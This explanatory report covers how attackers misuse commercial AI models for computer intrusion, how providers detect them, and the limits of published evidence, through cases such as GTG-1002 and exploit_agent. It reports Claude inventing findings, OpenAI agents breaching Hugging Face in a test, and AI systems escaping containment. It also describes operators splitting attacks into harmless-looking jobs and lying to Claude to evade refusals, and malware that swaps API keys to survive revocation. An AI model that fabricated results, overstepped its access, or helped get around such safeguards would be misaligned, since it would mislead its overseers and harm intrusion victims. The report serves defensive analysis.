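# Misuse of commercial AI models for computer intrusion: detection by providers, disclosure of vulnerabilities, and the law

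## What does an intrusion involve, and where does a commercial AI model come into it?

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with whatever the intruder does once inside. Spies, thieves and political activists were breaking into computers decades before AI models could help them. Since at least 2023, some of them have also used AI models that companies sell to the public, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These companies, the models' providers, can look for attackers' requests because every request to a commercial model passes through their computers. Providers close the accounts they judge malicious and publish reports on some of the cases. The same models also find so many software flaws that the people who have to fix them are under strain. Much of the law on who may look for such flaws, and on who is responsible for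 the harm, dates from before these models existed.

### The stages of an intrusion

Calder Freight is an invented haulage company with 150 employees, one office and a website where customers track their deliveries. A criminal group wants money from it.

The group begins by reading the company's website and the staff's public profiles to learn who handles payments, and by scanning the company's internet-facing machines to see what software runs on them. For later use, it also rents servers and obtains malicious software and a web address that looks like a fuel supplier's.

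Then they have to get in, which they may do through a person or through the software behind the delivery website. A clerk, for example, might receive an invoice that seems to come from the fuel supplier, follow the link and type a password into a false login page. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what it should not, and an *exploit* is a program or procedure that uses one. The software's maintainer, the person or group responsible for it, corrects the flaw by issuing a *patch*. If the maintainer issued a patch in March and Calder Freight has still not installed it in June, the criminals can read about the flaw in public sources and use it.

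A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so even a careful customer has no patch to install. Finding one has traditionally taken rare skill. In May 2026 Google reported that it had, for the first time, seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit.

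Once inside Calder Freight, the group has only the clerk's rights. The clerk can read invoices but cannot install programs on other people's machines, so the intruders look for an administrator's password, or for a second vulnerability that raises the account's permissions. They set up another way in, in case the clerk changes the password, and they try to pass for ordinary staff or to disable the security software. They move from the clerk's computer to the file server and then to the backups, which security specialists call lateral movement, and learn the layout of the network as they go. They copy contracts and payroll records to a server of their own. Finally, they extort the company by encrypting its files, demanding payment for the key and threatening to publish what they took. A spy interested in one of Calder Freight's customers would take much the same steps but skip the extortion,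 and might stay unnoticed for months.

Defenders share a vocabulary for describing intrusions, called ATT&CK, which is maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE (2026) describes it as an openly accessible knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real incidents. MITRE's *Get Started* guide defines a tactic as the reason for an action and a technique as the way of carrying it out. Stealing passwords is a tactic, which MITRE lists as "credential access", and the false login page is a technique for doing it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the part of the catalogue covering company networks and cloud services now holds 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 finer sub-techniques, and entries on 178 groups and 57 campaigns. Older studies count 14 tactics because MITRE did not split "defense evasion" into hiding from the defenders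 and breaking their tools until April 2026.

MITRE includes only observed behaviour and records each move separately, which suits a human team better than an AI model that makes many moves by itself. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of accounts that Anthropic banned, points out that ATT&CK had no number for a model that links the stages of an attack and decides without a human what to do next. MITRE's entry on a spying campaign of September 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, illustrates the difficulty. It describes scanning, password theft and data collection much as it would for human intruders, and the reader learns mainly from the summary at the top how little the humans did. The October release added AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

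### Chat, API and coding agent

The group attacking Calder Freight could use a commercial model in three ways at almost any of these stages. The way they choose affects what the provider can observe.

Chat is the simplest way to use a model. A person types a question on a website or in an app, reads the answer and does everything else by hand. The provider receives both sides of the conversation and knows which account it came from, but does not learn what happens afterwards. If the model drafts a polite reminder from a fuel supplier, the provider cannot tell from the draft whether anyone sent it, or to whom.

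An API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests to the model without a person typing them. The program identifies itself with an API key, a secret string that is also used to bill the key's owner. Many businesses build their own products on another company's model, so the provider may know its customer but little about the person using the product. An unauthorised person may also be using the key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, reports misuse that involved credentials stolen from business customers, and says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

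The third way is a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs code and uses tools over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's own machine, but Anthropic's *Data policies* state that it sends all prompts and model outputs to the company over the network. The model also needs the result of one step to choose the next, so the provider receives those results too. An intruder who works through a coding agent therefore gives the provider something close to a running record of the intrusion, far more than a chat user does. However, the provider does not see what the intruder does in another window, and it cannot see whether the target's owner agreed to a test. When the agent runs in Anthropic's cloud instead, a proxy also logs its outgoing network traffic.

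A coding agent is a model with *scaffolding* around it, and attackers can build their own scaffolding on top of an API. A bare model takes in text and returns text. Scaffolding is software that gives the model a task and a list of tools. When the model's reply names a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back so the model can choose the next step. Scaffolding can also keep notes between sessions or divide a job among several copies of the model. Without it, someone in the criminal group has to paste each scan result into a chat window and carry out the advice. Scaffolding lets the work continue overnight, against Calder Freight and twenty other companies. Guru and colleagues expect it to become the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest, because AI help with single techniques is becoming common. Their forecast is based on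 accounts that one provider banned, so it leaves out attackers the provider didn't detect.

### What the provider keeps

An attacker can spread an attack over requests that are each harmless on their own, so a provider has reason to worry only if it can connect them. It may not be able to, because it may have lost access to the earlier request a week later. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

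By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can have "zero data retention", which means OpenAI does not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for such customers judge each interaction separately. Anthropic took the opposite approach in June 2026. It keeps prompts and answers for its most capable models for at least 30 days, both on its own platform and on other companies' cloud platforms, according to its *Covered Models* page. It has since temporarily exempted some business customers.

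OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards letting the customer hold the stored data while automated systems search it for patterns. In OpenAI's version, the company learns the type and severity of a suspected misuse but sees none of the text. In Anthropic's, the warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This arrangement should work well for a bank whose access key has been stolen, but it would do less against a customer who was the attacker. Both companies offer it only to organisations they consider eligible.

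Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, in which case no company receives the prompts or has an account to close. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes actors who use different models at different points of the same operation. A provider's report on an attack may therefore cover only the part that went through its own service.

### The same request from two people

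Suppose Calder Freight's IT manager asks a model to check the delivery server for known flaws. The model would find out which version of the software is running, look up the published vulnerabilities and report which of them apply. The criminal group could ask for the same check in the same words. Security people call such a request *dual use*. The two cases differ in whether the company has given permission, which anyone can claim to have. Refusing both requests may leave the manager with an unfixed flaw while the criminals turn to an ordinary scanning program, but helping with both saves the criminals time.

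Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes a North Korean group, Emerald Sleet, that used a language model to understand a vulnerability in a Windows support tool. The flaw had been public since 2022, and thousands of administrators had reason to ask about it. Microsoft already tracked the servers and other infrastructure that the group used, so it did not have to judge the group by its questions, and it passed what it observed there to OpenAI. A provider without this outside knowledge has to infer intent from the traffic or check who its customers are.

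### Who wants what

The attackers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, sellers of commercial spyware and politically motivated individuals. Their victims want to keep intruders out or, if that fails, to learn quickly what was taken. A victim sees strange logins and missing files but often cannot tell that the attacker used a model; the model's provider has that information.

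The provider wants to stop misuse and also to keep its customers, and these aims conflict. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic wrote that it expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Its threat reports warn other defenders, but they also present the company to the public as vigilant and its product as powerful, which is a reason to read their claims about severity with some care.

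Security researchers look for vulnerabilities so that someone can fix them. They need a model that does not refuse the work, and some assurance that nobody will sue or prosecute them for it. Maintainers, many of them unpaid volunteers, want to hear of a flaw privately and have time to prepare a patch before it becomes public. Governments run systems that attackers break into, prosecute intruders and regulate providers. Some also employ intruders. For example, Microsoft links one of the groups in its 2024 report to a specific unit of Russian military intelligence.

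### From the first joint report to a regular series

Microsoft and OpenAI published that report together, in two parts, on 14 February 2024. It covered five groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most of their requests were routine. The Russian group researched satellite communication and radar and asked for help with basic scripts. The Iranian group drafted deceptive emails, including one that claimed to come from an international development agency. One of the Chinese groups used the model much like a search engine, and when it asked for code with a possibly malicious purpose, the model declined. Microsoft had seen no "particularly novel or unique" attacks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) said that GPT-4, then the company's leading model, gave attackers "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what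 they could get from public tools without AI. OpenAI closed the accounts and promised to keep the public informed. Microsoft promised to alert other providers when it saw attackers using their models.

Google published its own analysis in January 2025, and Anthropic issued reports in March, August and November of that year. In October, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including some involved in scams and covert propaganda as well as intrusion. They still saw attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that attackers had begun to deploy malicious software that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The two findings can both be right, since OpenAI was describing what people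 did with its own models and Google was looking at attackers' use of AI more widely.

In 2026, AI companies published threat reports every few months. OpenAI released one in February and another, the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), in June. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for May described attackers applying generative models on an "industrial scale". Anthropic's September report included 37 pages on cyber operations alone, and Anthropic warned that it had chosen the most notable cases rather than typical ones. The latest in Google's series, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, opens with attackers who have moved from typing prompts to running several autonomous agents together.

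## What have attackers been caught doing with commercial models?

In mid-2025 a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them, and in some cases demanded more than $500,000. According to Anthropic's August 2025 report, Claude scanned for ways in, collected passwords and helped choose which files to steal. It also went through the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes.

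Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes a program and has a model write it. A criminal who works this way does not need to understand a hospital's accounts, or even much of its network. But a person still directed the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, notes that the intrusions began from remote-access connections that were already compromised, and that humans stayed "very much in the loop".

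OpenAI's cases from the same year were more modest, with attackers taking ChatGPT's answers and doing the rest of the work themselves. In June 2025 it reported a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware disguised as a tool for video-game players. The developer opened a new account for each conversation, made one improvement and abandoned the account. OpenAI found no sign that the malware had spread widely. In October, Nimmo and colleagues described three more groups. Russian-speaking criminals were working on a password stealer and a program for controlling other people's computers. Korean-speaking operators were developing malware, and their activity overlapped with a campaign against embassies in Seoul. A Chinese-speaking group with an interest in Taiwan's chip industry wrote deceptive emails in several languages. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests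 but supplied code with ordinary uses that the criminals could build into their tools.

### The campaign of September 2025

A month before that OpenAI report, Anthropic had noticed a much larger operation in its own traffic. A group it called GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI) had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

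The group built scaffolding that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators lied to Claude about why they wanted it done. The scaffolding kept track of the whole attack and could resume it days later. The tools it used were mostly open-source security programs.

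Anthropic gives two examples of how the model and its human operators divided the work. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit, testing it and using it to get in. The human spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In the other, the model spent two to six hours searching a victim's database and sorting the contents by their value to an intelligence service, while the human's part took five to twenty minutes. People picked the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and what to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

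Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. It also found signs that GTG-1002 had handed other teams its access to some networks, and closing accounts would not have removed those teams from those networks.

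### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, soon complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that defenders can look for in their own records. Without them, outsiders could not check the story or make much use of it. Beaumont added that existing security products should already catch the open-source tools the group had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked in Ars Technica why attackers would get such cooperation from models that frustrate everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

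Anthropic's own report partly answers Tentler's question. The group succeeded against only a handful of about 30 targets, and the model invented some of its findings, so the group's experience was perhaps not so different from that of other users.

The figure of 80 to 90% is harder to defend. Anthropic bases it on the pace and pattern of the activity, with thousands of requests at the peak, several per second. That is faster than a person can type, but speed alone shows only that software was sending the requests, and software can do that while leaving the model very little to decide. Anthropic also observed that far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggests that Claude was sifting stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader. This is better evidence of autonomy, but it does not yield a percentage, and Anthropic did not publish the counts behind its estimate.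 The percentage also measures effort, so the few minutes in which a person decided to attack a government agency barely affect it.

I think Beaumont was right about the missing indicators.

Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report prints indicators for several cases. Outside investigators have also described similar operations. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from the security company Tenable, counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 in which AI systems attacked others with little or no supervision, or escaped their containment. One of the attackers got in through a victim's AI workflow platform and held a database to ransom. ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, summarises a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek against more than 460 servers.

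These later cases make Anthropic's description of GTG-1002 more plausible, but they do not confirm its details. The link to the Chinese state still depends on Anthropic's judgement, for which it published no evidence. Even if Anthropic is entirely right, the campaign was unusual for its time. Mandiant, the Google unit that investigates break-ins for clients, wrote in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

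### Malware that calls a model, and a zero-day

Google investigates intrusions as well as selling a model, so it can study attackers' software as well as their prompts. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported malware that contacts a model while it runs. Most malware carries all its instructions with it, which helps security products recognise it, but a program that requests new instructions from a model can look different each time. One example, PROMPTFLUX, used Gemini to rewrite its own code but was still an experiment. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had already used another, PROMPTSTEAL, against victims in Ukraine, where it obtained commands for collecting information from a computer from an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reports more malware of this type in February 2026, which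 requested pieces of source code from Gemini as it ran.

PROMPTSPY, Android spyware discovered by the security company ESET, uses Gemini to operate the phone. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the place to tap or swipe. The only known use was to stop the phone from closing the program, but the goal is not fixed in the program's main instructions, so Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the developers meant it for other tasks too. The developers made the program's API key remotely replaceable so that it could keep using Gemini if Google cancelled the key. Google disabled the accounts and other resources it could link to the developers, and found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

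Attackers can also use a model earlier, when they write the malware. Google found two programs aimed at Ukrainian organisations that contained harmless model-written code to hide what they did. One checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places purely as padding. The finished programs do not need a model, so no model provider can switch them off.

The zero-day that Google reported in May 2026 also belongs to this earlier stage. Several well-known criminals were working together to attack many organisations at once through a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Their exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but they would still have needed a valid password for each victim. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker.

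Google does not believe that the criminals used Gemini, so it had no record of their conversations with a model and judged from the exploit itself. The script had many tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The flaw was also of a kind that language models are suited to finding. The software's developer had written an exception into the login check, assuming that certain requests could be trusted. Abusing such an exception doesn't crash the software, so conventional testing tools tend to miss the flaw, but a reader who understands what the developer intended can see the contradiction.

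Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The evidence is better for its role in writing the exploit, because a script's comments and layout reveal a good deal about who wrote it. A skilled person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

Google observed APT45, a North Korean government hacking group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks collecting so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

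### Four operations from Anthropic's 2026 report

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the methods it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. Its cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Four operations show how different the attackers were from one another.

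**GTG-20006** spied on Ukraine and its supporters. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 planned attacks on, scanned or attacked more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and companies that make military drones, though not all of them were necessarily breached. It stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. It also reached travellers through at least three companies that run hotel wifi, a method that Microsoft described in its own report in July 2026.

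AI agents registered web addresses for the group, sent its deceptive emails and watched for victims who responded. Other agents monitored whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware and, if so, altered it until it went unnoticed again. Defenders used to gain time by detecting a tool, since the attackers had to build another. Anthropic argues that attackers can now replace tools faster than defenders can detect them, "at least in theory". The humans chose each target and otherwise mostly adjusted the agents' instructions.

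**GTG-50014** covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied over 2,100 sets of access tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. An access token keeps a user signed in, so whoever steals it may not need the password. According to Anthropic, AI agents did "nearly all of the work". In another case, the criminals started with one stolen token and had full control of a victim's cloud systems roughly three hours later.

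These operators often gave the model a general goal, such as getting data out of a particular company, and left it to work out how the company's systems were arranged. Many did not understand those systems themselves. They stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment-card records, from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. The only evidence for some of their other successes is their own claims. For example, they told an energy company that they could control the car chargers in its customers' homes.

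**GTG-10007** was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive security job. Anthropic identified the students as members of a larger team, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the operation as the work of the two students. The team targeted about 50 organisations. It stole student data from an education company, and citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

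The team stood out mainly for its continuous search for new vulnerabilities. Agents examined the software inside network equipment, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tried them on the team's own copies of the products. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These may not all be real, since Claude had often overstated its findings for GTG-1002. Anthropic says the team did confirm several previously unknown flaws in a different target, a major security product, in its laboratory. When working by hand inside victims' networks, the team concentrated on organisations in China.

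**GTG-50029** was a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, running the campaign for a month on stolen API keys. With Claude's help, the activist developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The stolen data included about 140,000 records showing people's political opinions, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors.

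The activist then used Claude to help build a search engine that combined the stolen material with tens of millions of entries from older leaks. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement, and the harm to those people does not end when Anthropic closes an account.

The study by Guru and colleagues of 832 banned accounts is a better guide than these four cases to how the typical offender uses Claude.

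### Google's reports of autumn 2026

Google's investigators found similar work on victims' systems. In one case from Google's report of 8 September, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an autonomous attack program from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The program collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). It handled its own errors and kept changing its network address without an operator. At the end of October, Google and Mandiant published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), with advice for companies facing such intrusions.

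The report of 16 November describes a system that Google Threat Intelligence Group found on a server and calls exploit_agent. Data on the server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The system uses several AI agents, running on both commercial models and models on the attacker's own machines. The agents monitor popular web software for new patches and compare the code before and after each patch to find the flaw it fixed. The system then writes an exploit and launches it at sites that may not have installed the patch yet. Calder Freight would be an easy victim because it left a March patch uninstalled until June.

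*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe this is the first attack that AI ran from end to end. Google itself says only that attackers used AI "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which doesn't include choosing victims or carrying out whatever the attackers wanted to do to them. In an interview for *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026), Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, also limited the claim to finding the flaw, writing the exploit and gaining access. Google did find scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing a way back in, and one of these scripts deleted rival attackers' equivalent tools.

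The same report puts the current threat at "Stage 5". Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, explains this as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That description fits exploit_agent better than the headlines do, because somebody installed it and supplied API keys. Its configuration file contained a note in Russian on where to put the keys. This note is most of the evidence about who was behind the system, and it suggests a Russian-speaking developer or user. Google did not name a group or a government.

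Other attackers in the November report automated less. They attacked an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia using open-source frameworks for penetration testing, which is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. According to a passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, these frameworks handled "discrete phases" of live intrusions. In August, attackers had also used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut, an Australian program for managing printers, and to compile lists of targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations that used the program.

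Much of what attackers generate with AI still fails. After the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. A system like exploit_agent can tolerate many failures because it tests its exploits by using them, but this leaves many traces that a defender can find.

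### From adviser to unattended operation

The least autonomous use, asking questions and copying the answers, is still common. The malware developers OpenAI described worked this way, as did some of the Claude users in Anthropic's 2026 report. GTG-20006 also had the model run commands on victims' systems, but a human decided on each target. GTG-1002 let the model work longer between approvals. The ShinyHunters affiliates and the French-speaking activist let agents work on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

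Anthropic also saw scheduled jobs that ran unattended. GTG-10007 used 13 agents to gather public military and government material, and GTG-20006 used jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage. Criminals and spies could schedule jobs like these long before language models existed. An unattended program that chooses how to attack an unfamiliar system is a more important change, and exploit_agent comes closest to that among the cases directed by attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, with no attacker directing them.

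Anthropic reports that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more damage. Autonomy mainly lets an attacker target more victims for less money, including small ones that were not worth a skilled person's time before.

People have continued to choose whom to attack, review what the agents bring back and decide how to make money from it. A spy agency has reasons to choose its own targets, and a criminal is unlikely to leave a ransom negotiation to a program that makes things up. Attackers have more readily given up approving steps in the middle of an attack. In 2025 GTG-1002's operators read the model's findings before they allowed it to use an exploit, but a year later exploit_agent launched its exploits without human approval.

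## How much do the models add to what attackers could already do?

Many of the criminals and spies in these cases would have broken into somebody's network without a model. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that in AI evaluation generally, the word most often refers to a change in people's capability or performance resulting from access to AI. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic uses it for the extra harm an attacker causes with AI, and looks for that harm in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

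A rough formula keeps the possible meanings apart:

expected harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

A model could raise any of these factors. Suppose the group that attacked Calder Freight can try 20 companies a month by hand and gets into 5% of them, or one company. With a coding agent, it tries 200 a month and gets into only 3% because the agent is clumsier, but that is six companies. A researcher who measured only the success rate would conclude that the model had made the group less effective.

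### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised the activity, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

Users of 574 of the 832 accounts (69%) sought Claude's help in developing capabilities, nearly always malware. About 65% wanted to disguise files or code so that security products would not recognise them, and 55% wanted to disable or get around those products. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) were used for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Yet Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them, was used on 80% of all the accounts, so most users seem to have used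 an agent mainly to write code.

Between the first and second six months of the year, requests for help in developing capabilities fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Searches for user accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%. An attacker usually needs the last two only after breaking into the system. Over the same period, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

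### How the risk score works

Anthropic's rating, the AI Risk Enablement Score, runs from 0 to 100 and has three components. "Threat", worth up to 35 points, covers the clarity of the person's intent, their skill, their efforts to avoid detection and any intelligence about them. "Vulnerability", also worth up to 35, covers how far the model could enable the harm, not software flaws. An API or a coding agent scores higher here than chat because it can automate actions. "Impact", worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences.

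Traditional risk formulas multiply such components because an attack that lacks an essential one will fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they wanted to identify accounts that deserved a defender's attention, and an account can deserve it while one component is still zero. Three invented accounts show the difference. The last column gives the product of the components, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum.

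| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware developer with no known victim | 28 | 21 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Amateur who produces a working exploit without meaning harm | 0 | 28 | 15 | 43 | 0 |
| Petty criminal with a modest scheme | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 0.064 |

Multiplication ranks the petty criminal highest and gives no weight to the malware developer, whom a provider would want to stop before the malware reached anyone. Addition ranks the developer above the criminal. However, a high score does not predict a successful attack, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The hypothetical developer has harmed nobody and still scores above the study's mean of 46.8.

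They also tried simpler measures of danger, which worked badly. GTG-1002, the group behind the spying campaign of September 2025, scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across the sample, the correlation between the number of techniques and the score was only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. A list of techniques does not show whether a person used them one by one over a month or an agent linked them in an afternoon.

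### Weaknesses of the study

The study includes only people who were caught, and the researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, so careful attackers are probably missing. Attackers who spread their work across many accounts are also hard to count. The Russian-speaking developer who abandoned each ChatGPT account after one improvement would have appeared in a study like this as many minor offenders, or not at all. Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample selected this way cannot establish that.

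Anthropic also scored its own data, partly by using its own model, Claude, to grade each person's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Removing that grade hardly changes the ranking of the accounts, but much of the rest of the score comes from Anthropic's classifiers and investigators, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to score them again.

Some of the findings may follow from how the score works. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, almost 10 above the mean, and Guru and colleagues treat lateral movement as the best marker of a dangerous user. But the impact component counts real consequences, so someone already moving around a victim's network will tend to score high regardless of what the model contributed.

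The rise from 33% to 56% has at least two other possible causes. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of it, since Anthropic would then find more serious intrusions even if attackers changed nothing. Claude also improved during the year, and because the vulnerability component measures what the model could do for the user, the same request could score higher after an upgrade. Anthropic could test the first explanation by running its current detectors over traffic from the first six months, if it kept that traffic.

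Almost all of the rise in "medium risk or higher" must have been from low to medium. Anthropic gave 11 months of its data to the telecoms company Verizon, which studies data breaches every year. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in that version of the data counted as high or critical risk.

The change in what people asked for is better evidence than the change in their scores because it does not depend on the points system, though it still depends on whom Anthropic caught. The study does not measure uplift directly, because nobody knows what these people would have done without Claude.

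### Speed, cost and new abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from their own cases. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given any of three malware-writing groups abilities beyond what public sources offered. They thought the Chinese-speaking group mainly wanted "incremental efficiency". Its members discussed the finer points of encryption but then protected their traffic with a single fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their deceptive emails. OpenAI could not verify what the groups did with ChatGPT's answers elsewhere.

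Anthropic agreed in September 2026 that criminals had searched the internet for badly protected systems long before AI. But it argued that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state teams and individuals, so that a lone activist could sustain a campaign that, in Anthropic's judgement, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

The two positions are closer than they sound. They were taken eleven months apart, and the models improved in between. The companies were also answering different questions. OpenAI asked whether a technique was already publicly available, while Anthropic asked whether this particular attacker could have used it without the model. Published instructions for an exploit are of little use to someone who cannot program. A model that writes and runs the exploit gives that person a new ability, even if security professionals already know the technique.

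To test whether the methods were familiar, Verizon counted how many malicious programs in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue already used each technique that Anthropic's banned users sought help with. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. This supports OpenAI's view that attackers mostly asked for help with well-known methods, but the count could not have revealed a wholly new method, because ATT&CK lists only what investigators have already seen.

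### What victims' records show

Verizon's own data cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and come from almost a hundred contributors, including incident responders, police forces and insurers. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods that banned Claude users sought help with, but it accounted for 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that better-written emails may not fool more employees. However, because the 16% is a share of all breaches, it would also stay the same if phishing and every other method grew at the same rate.

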